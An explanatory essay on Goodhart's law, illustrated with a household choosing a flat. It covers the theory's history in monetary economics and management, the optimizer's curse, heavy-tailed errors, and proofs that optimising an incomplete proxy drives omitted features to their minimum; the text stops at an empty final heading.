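# Goodhart's Law and Goal Definition: Why You Get What You Optimise For

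## What does it mean to say that you get what you optimise for?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to the thing it stands for once people start basing decisions on it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist who made the point about the money supply in 1975, half as a joke. Psychologists, management scholars, anthropologists and computer scientists have described similar problems in their own fields, and the slogan "you get what you optimise for" now covers most of them. The slogan is a warning about the gap between what people want and the measure or rule they use to pursue it. It usually comes with the advice to work out what you want before you look for the best way to get it. Both belong to decision theory, the study of how people and other agents choose and how they should.

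### A flat chosen by commuting time

A decision process consists of a set of options, a way of searching them and a criterion for choosing. For a household renting a flat in a new city, the options are the available flats it can afford. It might search them by setting filters on a listings site and going to viewings. This household's only criterion is which flat has the shortest journey to work.

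The household cares about more than the journey. It also wants to sleep at night, have money left after the rent, and have room for a visiting grandmother. Its *goal* is everything it cares about in this decision, taken together, and determines how it would rank the flats if it knew all the facts about them. An *objective* is one component of the goal, such as low rent or a quiet street. Decision analysts call an objective *fundamental* when people want it for its own sake in the decision at hand, and a *means* objective when they want it only because it helps with another. A short commute is probably a means objective for most people, who want the free hour or the better mood it brings. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, though hardly any household has one written down.

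Commuting time is this household's *proxy*, the measure or rule it actually uses to score options in place of the goal. A *target* is a proxy that people or machines get a reward for improving. If the household hires a relocation agent and promises a bonus for every minute under thirty, commuting time becomes a target. The agent then has a reason to make the number small, and may not care much how that happens.

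*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for, or pushes towards, high scores on its proxy. Someone who views five flats and takes the nearest is applying light pressure, and will probably get an ordinary flat. Running a script over nine thousand listings and taking the nearest is heavy pressure, and the result could easily be a converted storeroom above the station.

A little notation makes the cost of a bad choice precise. Write G(x) for the value of flat x by the goal and M(x) for its score on the proxy, with both on the same scale. The *discrepancy* for that flat is M(x) − G(x). If the process picks the flat x* with the highest M, then

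regret = (highest G among the available flats) − G(x*).

If the best available flat is worth 80 to the household and the chosen one is worth 55, the regret is 25. *Felt regret*, the emotion of wishing one had chosen otherwise, is a separate quantity that researchers measure by questionnaire. A household that never saw the better flat may be quite content in the worse one, so its felt regret can be low even though its regret is 25.

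### Three claims in one slogan

People who repeat the slogan may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most basic claim is that a process delivers what its actual criterion favours, which may not be the stated one. The household can say that it wants a nice place to live, but if it sorts the listings by commute time and takes the top one, it will get a short commute. The claim becomes circular if an observer infers the actual criterion from the results, because then no result could contradict it. To make the claim testable, the observer has to identify the criterion independently, by reading the bonus scheme or the filter settings, and then predict the choices. The claim would be false if changing the operating criterion, with the same options and the same search, left the choices unchanged, or if choices kept following the stated aim despite a rule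 that favoured something else. It is true almost by construction for a sorting script, but it can only be a tendency for people, since some of them do good work that no one rewards.

A further claim is that optimising a poor criterion can hurt the goal. One clear case is enough to establish this, and an opponent would have to show that a better proxy score never comes with a worse result, which nobody seems to defend. The disagreement is about how often harm happens and how bad it gets. Cutting the commute from an hour to half an hour probably makes the household better off, but cutting it further to five minutes may mean giving up the quiet street and the spare room. *Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the goal starts to get worse. The claim that hard optimisation *usually* ends this way would be wrong if, in most cases, the goal kept improving with the proxy,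 only more slowly.

The advice that defining the goal first reduces regret is a claim about a procedure, and it does not follow from the warning. A person could accept that processes deliver what their criterion favours and that poor criteria do damage, yet conclude that people should search less hard or trust their judgement more. A written goal is also another proxy, because any list leaves things out. The advice would be mistaken if people who defined their goals first ended up with options no better, by their own goals, than similar people who went straight to the listings. It would be harmful if the list made them overlook something they would otherwise have noticed at the viewing.

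The advice is hard to test because a researcher needs to know people's goals to calculate regret. The obvious way to learn those goals is to ask people to write them down, which is the procedure being tested. A study that scores everyone's choices against such lists favours the people who had a list when they chose.

### Reflecting on a purpose and optimising for it

In *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt divides making something as good as possible into two stages. The first is to ask what the thing is for and what counts as good in the circumstances. The second is to optimise for that purpose by searching for the options that serve it best. Cotton-Barratt suspects that only the searching *feels* like optimisation to the person doing it, and uses "over-optimization" to mean too much searching on behalf of a given purpose.

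In an exaggerated example, Alice, a busy executive, is running late for a meeting in a nearby city and tells her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible. She expects him to compare a taxi with a train. He finds that the taxi would take about 90 minutes and the train 100, counting the wait and the travel at each end, then looks for faster options. A helicopter would take 65 minutes, and a driver who ignores the speed limit could do the trip in 60. Taking such a driver to the helicopter would cut the trip to 57 minutes, and taking off from a closer patch of land, with or without permission, would bring it under 55. Bob's last idea is to clear the street for a private jet and have Alice jump with a skydiving instructor onto the roof of the hotel.

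Each of these plans satisfies Alice's instruction better, but they get steadily worse for Alice. She starts to care about the budget once it reaches thousands of dollars, and she does not want to take legal or physical risks. She did not think to mention this, and she did not need to when the options were a taxi and a train.

Cotton-Barratt points out that Bob thought of the taxi and the train first because they are common, and they are common because they are often good choices. His first two options therefore reflected a good deal of knowledge about cost, safety and the law that was missing from his criterion. When he searched further afield, he lost the benefit of that knowledge. The same is true of the household. A person who views five flats recommended by a friend can manage with a crude rule, because the friend has already ruled out the storerooms.

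Bob could do better by reflecting more, perhaps by asking Alice a question or two. Or he could optimise less, by taking the first plan that looks pretty good, or by collecting several decent plans and going with his gut. Cotton-Barratt does not think it is obvious which works better in general, and expects some mixture to be best in many cases, but is "generally a big fan" of reflection and suggests spending 3 to 30% of the time for an activity on it. An accompanying toy calculation assumes that every doubling of the time spent on reflection makes the results 10% better. Quality then grows as t^0.14, where t is the share of time that goes to reflection, and the share left for doing the work is 1 − t. The product of the two is highest when reflection gets about 12% of the time. Cotton-Barratt describes this as a scribble, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed gain. At 5% per doubling,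 the best share drops below 7%.

Heavy optimisation is still sometimes appropriate. In the final of a chess tournament with a large prize, the purpose is to win, and more reflection on it would add little. Sometimes a few options are hundreds of times better than the rest on a dimension that matters, and a person who stops early will miss them. A defender of Bob might add that a frantic search can turn up a better idea, such as having Alice join the start of the meeting by video from a car that keeps to the speed limit. Cotton-Barratt also recommends hard search as a way of generating possibilities, provided nobody feels bound to take the highest-scoring option. Because the story of Alice and Bob is invented, it can show how a search goes wrong while every step looks like progress, but not how often real assistants behave like Bob or whether the extra reflection would have been worth the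 time.

### The money supply

Goodhart's remark, by contrast, came out of an actual and rather technical failure. In the late 1960s he was an adviser at the Bank of England, where economists disagreed about how predictable the demand for money was. The demand for money is the amount of money that people and firms choose to hold, which can be predicted with an equation from incomes and interest rates. In his professional memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether such an equation held in Britain. In 1970 he answered that it looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for broad money (£M3), which includes deposits that earn interest.

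The Bank used the finding as one argument for a reform. The main British banks had been under direct limits on credit more or less continuously since 1939. If the equation held, the authorities could drop the limits and manage money through interest rates, and in 1971 they did so under a policy called *Competition and Credit Control*. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew much faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart writes that the equation had failed "within a couple of years of being estimated".

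Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart thinks much of the explanation lies in the reform itself, which gave banks a reason to compete for deposits by paying attractive interest on them. At one stage they paid so much that some borrowers could arguably make a profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The Bank's economists had come to a similar view at the time. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, found that M1 differed significantly from its forecasts in only a few quarters, while total holdings of broad money grew persistently faster than the equations predicted, and traced the difference to changes in the banks' behaviour after the reform. According to Needham (2012), in *Britain's money supply experiment, 1971-73*, the Bank concluded from the episode that tight control of the money supply was impracticable in Britain, while Conservative politicians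 concluded that the country needed tighter control.

Other countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdown almost always hit the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he turned this into a "law": an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it to control something. His encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the line as a "humorous, throwaway" one that rested on "some limited empirical observation". When he quotes it in the memoir, he leaves out "tend to" and says the regularity "will collapse", but the original hedged version fits the evidence better.

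The entry mentions that countries tended to choose the measure whose relationship with incomes had looked most stable up to then. That alone would lead to some disappointment, because the best record among several candidates is partly luck. But if luck were the only cause, the chosen measure should afterwards have done about as well as the others, and in Britain £M3 did clearly worse than M1. So something about the new regime probably mattered too. It is much less clear that anyone was gaming a target, which is how most people now read the law. Nobody paid the banks to increase £M3, which changed as a side effect of their competing for business under new rules.

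The American economist Robert Lucas made a more theoretical argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated from past data reflects how people behaved under the policy of the time. When the policy changes, people have reason to behave differently, so the old estimate is a poor guide to the new policy's effects. *Goodhart's law* presents this as the core of Goodhart's point too, and argues that the law is somewhat more general because the authorities also respond to a target. Once they have announced one, they want to report success, and may change their own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the result.

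### Corrupted indicators and misplaced rewards

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar idea slightly earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. His idea, now called Campbell's law, is that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more apt the number is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

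Campbell used Chicago to illustrate how using a number to make decisions can corrupt the number. The city took elaborate precautions when counting votes and very few with the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the votes. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently no political decision had depended on the census. To show how the process itself can be damaged, he described police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, in all likelihood, some he had not committed. The confessions improved the statistics, but they also meant that burglars who admitted to more crimes could receive milder punishments. Campbell said he took such evidence seriously but acknowledged that it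 was mostly anecdotal.

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, also published in 1975, but on rewards rather than statistics. The updated version of his paper, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes the claims division of an American insurance company, which is one of its best cases. Management hoped for careful work. Outstanding employees got an annual raise of 5%, but each section could have at most two of them. Practically everyone else got 4%, and people whose negligence would have got them dismissed at many other firms got 3%. Excellence was therefore worth one percentage point, and so was avoiding gross negligence. But an employee who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, and Kerr writes that the company got attendance as a result.

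The rule did not even produce attendance reliably. It counted absences but ignored their length, so a worker close to the limit did best to stay at home until an earlier absence fell outside the six-month window.

Kerr's explanations for such schemes include managers' fascination with simple numbers and their focus on the behaviour that is easiest to see. He also mentions hypocrisy: sometimes the people in charge are getting just what they want, despite their official statements. This is the closest Kerr comes to claiming that processes deliver what their actual criterion favours, and he limits the claim by accepting that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees conscientious with no formal reward for it. His evidence is a collection of cases, and some are weaker than they look. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person legally incapacitated and $125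 for finding the person competent, and 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees are indefensible, but without figures from a county that paid the same for either finding, nobody can tell how many of the 570 findings they produced, because families may bring proceedings mainly when the case is clear.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, raised a different objection. They argued that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward scheme can be a sensible way to do it. If they are right, a firm that rewards one thing and asks for another has not necessarily made a mistake. The reward may cover only one part of the goal, with management relying on exhortation or professional pride for the rest. This argument does not justify the insurer's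 scheme, which gave careful work almost no support, but it does mean that each scheme has to be examined before it is called a "folly".

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. She was adapting Keith Hoskin, who, writing on the history of accountability in 1996, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern was writing about examinations and inspections, whereas Goodhart's subject was bank deposits. Her wording is more memorable than Goodhart's but also much stronger, because it drops his reference to statistics and his "tend to". Taken literally, it is false, since sprinters have spent more than a century trying to lower their hundred-metre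 times and the stopwatch remains an excellent measure of who runs fastest. Measures become unreliable as targets when they capture only part of what people care about, or when someone can improve the score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

A school system shows how these ideas differ. Suppose that marks at sixteen have always predicted how well pupils do at university, and that a ministry tries to improve university results by raising marks. If marks rise but university results don't, a statistical regularity has collapsed, as in Goodhart's case, though every mark may be honest. If teachers start to drill pupils on the exact questions in the test, they corrupt both the indicator and the teaching, which was Campbell's worry. If the ministry hopes for learning but pays schools according to attendance, it has committed Kerr's folly, even if the registers are accurate and attendance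 never correlated with learning. In the first case, the ministry needs to understand better what causes success at university. In the second, it needs safeguards on the test, or lower stakes. In the third, it should change what it pays for, because more accurate registers would not help.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

More recent definitions cover many kinds of optimiser, including machines. The *Goodhart's Law* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, refers to a proxy under optimisation pressure instead of Strathern's measure and target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal G, so it permits only states of the world where the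 proxy M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed, because none of the earlier ideas was formally stated. They sort the effects by mechanism and note that several mechanisms often operate together. The household's search for a flat can illustrate all four.

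- **Regressional:** choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors, so the flat with the shortest advertised commute is more likely than most to have an optimistic advertisement.
- **Extremal:** strong selection leads to extreme cases in which the familiar relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with the storeroom above the station.
- **Causal:** the decision maker's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a household shortens its commute by buying a motorcycle and does not get the cafés and parks that used to go with living near the centre.
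- **Adversarial:** other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, like a letting agent who knows how tenants sort their listings and quotes the driving time at five in the morning.

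## Why does the best-scoring option tend to disappoint?

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because every inexact measure produces it. Suppose the household stops sorting by commute and gives each listing an overall score, estimating noise, light and heating costs from the photographs and a map. The estimates are honest and right on average, but too high for some flats and too low for others. Even so, the flat with the highest score will tend to be worse than its score.

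### Half of a high score is error

Write ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the discrepancy M − G, so that

M = G + ξ.

To get exact numbers, we assume that G and ξ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A flat with G = 0 is average, and one with G = 2 is better than about 98% of the others.

Now take a flat that scores m. G and ξ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each must account for as much of the score as the other: E[G | M = m] = E[ξ | M = m]. The two expectations add up to m, and therefore

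E[G | M = m] = m/2.

A flat that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average, so its score is an overestimate by 1.5 on average. Similarly, a flat that scores −3 is probably not as bad as it looks. But nobody rents that one, so the household only finds out about the overestimates.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the best score among 100 flats averages about 3.5, and the flat with that score is worth about 1.8. Among 10,000 flats, the best score averages about 5.4, and the flat with that score is worth about 2.7. The household finds a better flat in the larger search, but the gap between score and value also grows, from 1.8 to 2.7. The most valuable flat is worth about 2.5 among 100 flats and 3.9 among 10,000, so regret, the household's shortfall from the best available flat, grows from about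 0.7 to 1.1.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the average overestimate when the errors are normal but not necessarily as large as the differences in quality. It is

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N,

where V is the variance of the error, λ is the *reliability* (the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality) and m_N is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. In the example V is 1, λ is one half and m_N is 2.5 for 100 flats, which gives 1.8 again. If the household viewed every flat and so raised the reliability to 0.9, the overestimate would drop to about 0.3.

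More opinions help only if their errors differ. An error that adds the same amount to every flat's score is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking. Errors do harm when the judges all overrate particular flats, such as those with flattering photographs. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The average score from twelve similar friends may therefore look reliable but still have nearly all the bias of one friend's score.

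### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this problem for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

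When one option is better than the rest, the curse weakens, though more slowly than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced the paper's figures after a reader found that they were too low. When the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21, and the procedure picks the best option 92% of the time. People can therefore choose correctly nearly always and still get less, on average, than they were told to expect.

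Disappointment and regret are therefore different quantities. In the illustration with three worthless options there is nothing to regret, since the alternatives were equally worthless. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two with an identity, which in the notation used here is

disappointment = (winning score − value of the best option) + regret.

For the household choosing among 100 flats, the winning score is about 1.0 higher than the value of the best flat, and the regret is about 0.7. Allowing for rounding, these add up to the disappointment of 1.8.

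Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, likewise attributes the curse to how the chosen option is valued, not to the choice itself. A person who picks the option with the highest estimate may be choosing as well as the information allows. The harm comes from using that estimate for something else. If the household treats its top score as a forecast of life in the new city and compares it with the flat it already lives in, it may move when it should have stayed.

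The *winner's curse* in auctions is closely related to the optimizer's curse. Suppose several firms bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, and each bids its honest estimate. The firm with the highest estimate wins and probably overpays. The winner's curse involves many estimates of one thing, while the optimizer's curse involves one estimate each of many things, but in both cases choosing the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate. As Arbuzov notes, if one of ten bidders knows the exact value and bids it, that bidder wins only when the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in five hundred auctions.

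### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. That expectation is the *prior*. When values and errors are normal, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + λ × (score − prior mean),

with λ the reliability of that score. In the household's case the prior mean is 0 and λ is one half, so the adjustment cuts a score of 3.5 to 1.8, which is what the flat is worth on average.

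A commenter on lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post that explains the method, objected that the adjusted scores are just new estimates with the same problem. The objection fails if the prior and the error model are right. A flat's original score is right on average across all the estimates the household might have made of it, including those that would not have put it at the top of the list. The adjusted scores are right on average given the scores the household actually has, so they stay right on average whichever flat it picks.

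But if every score is equally reliable, the adjustment pulls them all in by the same proportion without changing the ranking. The household rents the same flat, with more accurate expectations but the same regret. Berman and colleagues found something similar in simulations of experiments that compare several versions of a product or policy. No correction was best for every purpose. Uncorrected averages gave the least regret, because regret depends only on which version is chosen, and these averages use all the data to choose it.

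Shrinking changes the choice when some scores are much less reliable than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who takes the highest estimate will pick a bad option about nine times in ten. The best-looking bad option will typically have an estimate of around $96. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of $20, that estimate shrinks to less than $4, while an estimate of $12 for a good option stays close to $12.

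All this depends on the prior. If the household believes that flats vary twice as much in quality as they do, it will use a λ of 0.8 and expect 2.8 from a flat worth 1.8. It is also possible to shrink estimates too much. In simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), ordinary shrinkage did very well when the prior matched the truth. With the prior mean fixed at zero, it did worse as the true effects grew, because it pulled the estimates of real successes towards zero. Taking the estimates at face value did better as the effects grew.

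An adjusted score is still a proxy, and Arbital adds that a wide search will tend to find errors in the prior or in the assumed reliabilities. If the household has underestimated how unreliable basement listings are, its adjusted ranking will have too many basements near the top, and the more listings it searches, the more likely it is to end up in one.

### Rare large errors

So far the errors have had a typical size, and few have been far from it. Suppose instead that each flat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being overrated by 20, perhaps because someone typed an extra zero in the floor area, and that the proxy is otherwise exact. The true values still follow a standard normal distribution.

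Among 100 flats, the chance that at least one has the error is about 10%. If none does, the household gets the best flat, worth about 2.5. If one does, the household picks that flat, because no real difference in quality comes near 20 points. That flat is effectively chosen at random, so it is worth about 0 on average. The expected value of the pick is about 2.3, better than with ordinary errors. Among 1,000 flats, the chance of at least one such error rises to 63%, and the expected value falls to about 1.4.

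| Flats searched | Value of the best flat | Value of the pick, ordinary errors | Value of the pick, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The value of the chosen flat is lowest, at about 0.9, when the search covers around 2,500 flats. It recovers in larger searches because the error is bounded. Once a search includes many overrated flats, the best of them gets the highest score, since each has the same 20 points added. A million flats include about a thousand overrated ones, and the best of a thousand random flats is worth about 3.2.

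An overall correlation would not have warned the household. Across all flats, the proxy with rare errors has a correlation of about 0.85 with the goal, against 0.71 for the one with ordinary errors, and yet it does much worse in a search of 1,000. (It overrates flats by 0.02 on average, but subtracting 0.02 from every score would make it right on average without changing a single choice.)

Shrinkage would not have helped either if the household had assumed normal errors. It would have cut a score of 20 to about 14 and left that flat at the top of the list. A flat 20 standard deviations above average is all but impossible, so a better model would treat the score as a typing mistake and predict an ordinary flat. To build such a model, the household has to know what its very large errors look like, and it has hardly any experience of them.

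### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of incomes or city sizes, they become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. Normal distributions and all bounded distributions have light tails.

To score at least 5, a flat worth 1 needs an error of at least 4, while a flat worth 0 needs an error of at least 5. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, the better flat is about 110 times as likely to reach that score, and its advantage grows as scores rise. With exponentially distributed errors, the advantage is the same at every high score. When errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed form in which doubling the size of the error divides its probability by a fixed number, the advantage fades as scores rise. An error of 1,000 is hardly rarer than one of 999,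 so at very high scores the proxy barely distinguishes between the two flats.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post, describes the same contrast in terms of the winning option. If errors are normally distributed, an option with a huge score most likely has a good deal of both value and error. With heavy tails, the huge score usually comes from just one of the two, and if the errors have the heavier tail, it nearly always comes from error.

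The post grew into *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which proves both cases. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, Kwa and colleagues model optimisation as raising the score an option must reach to be accepted. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of an accepted option eventually returns to the average for all options. If the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

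These results describe what happens as the search grows without limit, and a search of ordinary size may be far too small for them to apply. The rare typing errors never exceed 20, so they are light-tailed, and the theorem implies that a large enough search will succeed. Yet the household that searches 2,500 flats does much worse than the one that stops at 100.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculated how well a proxy tracks the goal among the top-scoring fraction of options, for several combinations of tails in the goal and error distributions. In one case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal value first rises towards 1, then drops sharply and returns to one half. In the example they plot, the correlation between proxy and goal across all options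 is above 0.99999.

When errors are thick-tailed, a rough estimate is that selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.99, and that selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of about 0.99995. Under the corresponding formula for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would keep the score informative until selection reached roughly one option in fifty billion. The same correlation can therefore justify almost no selection or practically any amount, depending on the tail of the error distribution, which most datasets barely cover.

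The goal's tail also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1. If a few options are enormously better than the rest, a very high score probably belongs to one of them, so hard selection works well. The score becomes misleading when the errors have the heavier tail.

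They call the effect "weak" when the correlation among top scorers falls to about zero and "strong" when it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also look at what happens to the goal and define four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as the required score rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Power-law goal, errors with a lighter tail |
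| Benign | The score loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal errors |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, independent power-law errors |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Some cases in which the error depends on the goal |

The newer definitions are more useful to someone making a decision, because the household has to live in the flat it picks and is not affected by the correlation between score and quality among the other top scorers. However, the labels have different meanings in the two sets of definitions. When the goal is between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the case is "strong" in the 2024 sense and "weak" in the 2025 one.

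### When the error depends on the goal

Independent errors can waste a search, but they cannot make its result worse, on average, than a random choice. Whatever the required score, a better flat needs a smaller error to reach it, so it is at least as likely to qualify as a worse one. The flats that qualify are therefore at least as good, on average, as flats in general. For this reason, some readers of the forum post disliked the word "catastrophic" for an outcome that only returns people to where they started. Its authors replied that the starting point may itself be bad. Most households would not accept a flat picked at random from nine thousand listings.

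That guarantee no longer holds if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so the proxy looks equally trustworthy for good and bad options. The errors differ only in their tails, which are heavier for worse options. As the required score rises, the accepted options come increasingly from the worst part of the range, and their expected value on the goal falls without limit. Something similar could happen with flats if the worst ones had the fewest photographs in their listings and the guesses about them were occasionally far off.

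Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another case where the error depends on the goal. The goal's value is never below zero and averages 1, and options with low values are the most likely to have huge errors. Selecting for a high score then drives the goal's value towards zero, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter power-law tail. This happens because, when large errors are rarer overall, it takes an even poorer option to produce one. A lighter tail is therefore not automatically safer when the errors depend on the goal.

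They also show that dependence does no such harm when G and ξ are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The expected goal then rises in proportion to the required score:

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M) for large m.

The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, so in this setting the proxy only has to be positively correlated with the goal initially. The condition that the goal varies more than the error guarantees this. The correlation among top scorers still fades to zero, so the effect is benign.

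Selecting on a proxy can fail even when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal is standard normal, the error is normal with a variance of 4 for options within one standard deviation of average, and the proxy is exact for all other options. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middling options, because only they can be overrated. The paper gives the limit of the expected goal as 0. The limit should be 1, because the better options within the middle band still reach a high score more easily, but the example does show that the goal stops improving. Measuring the excellent options exactly makes the selection worse, because they no longer get lucky errors that raise their scores. If they were as error-prone as the middling options, the expected goal would keep rising.

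Real proxies seldom have independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to be violated in practice. In property listings, a photograph taken at noon in June can make a dark flat look bright, and no photograph shows how noisy a flat is. If a score leaves out noise, its error depends on how noisy the flat is. When quiet streets cost more or lie further from the station, a search for high scores will tend to lead away from them.

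## When does pushing a proxy further make things worse?

When the same rent has to cover both quiet and closeness, the household gives up some quiet to get a closer home. A score that leaves out noise doesn't show when the household has given up too much.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem. It represents a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each *feature* that a person cares about. More of any feature is better but uses more resources, so only some combinations are possible. Each feature has a lower bound. The person's goal depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A machine changes the state little by little until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

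Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that ranks posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the value of a state is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each. But well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers settle for a proxy that contains only revenue and engagement quality. If the two count equally, maximising the proxy raises each to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, which starts from a ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of features.

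The zeros are no accident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof is a short exchange argument:

1. Suppose the process has settled on the state with the highest proxy score, and some unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce that feature slightly. The proxy score stays the same, and some resources become free.
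3. Spend those resources on a little more of any feature that the proxy does count. The score goes up.
4. The original state therefore did not have the highest score, which contradicts the assumption.

If the nearest flat the household can afford is still fairly quiet, there should be a slightly noisier one, slightly nearer, at the same rent. But the theorem assumes that features can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and real listings may contain no such flat. It also assumes that every feature draws on the shared resources. The colour of the front door adds nothing to the rent, so searching for a short commute need not make the colour worse.

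In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the proof does not require anyone to want the feature used as the proxy. Suppose a person cares about only one feature and uses another as the proxy because the two have usually been correlated. If both need the same resources, fully optimising the proxy drives the feature the person cares about to its minimum, and the correlation disappears in the process.

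### Happiness and beauty

Neth works through a small example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The value of a state is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state divides the resources equally, so that 2^x = 2^y = 10. Both features are then about 3.32, and the state has a value of 6.64.

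Now suppose beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is x alone. By the theorem, y ends at 0. That still uses 2^0 = 1 of the 20 units, which leaves 19 for happiness, so x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25. The proxy therefore leads to the state (4.25, 0), worth 4.25.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the starting point. A world that starts at (3, 3) is worth 6, so it loses 1.75, while one that starts at (2, 2) is worth 4 and gains 0.25.

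Even the gain involves a lot of waste. The state (2, 2) uses only 8 of the 20 units. If the optimiser uses the other 12 first, happiness rises to 4 while beauty stays at 2, for a total value of 6. From then on, happiness can rise only at the expense of beauty, at a rate that starts at four units of beauty per unit of happiness and reaches nineteen by the end. Happiness gains only another quarter-unit while beauty falls to zero, so the total falls to 4.25. Comparing only the start and end hides this overoptimisation, because the total still rises from 4 to 4.25.

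### When the neglect does harm

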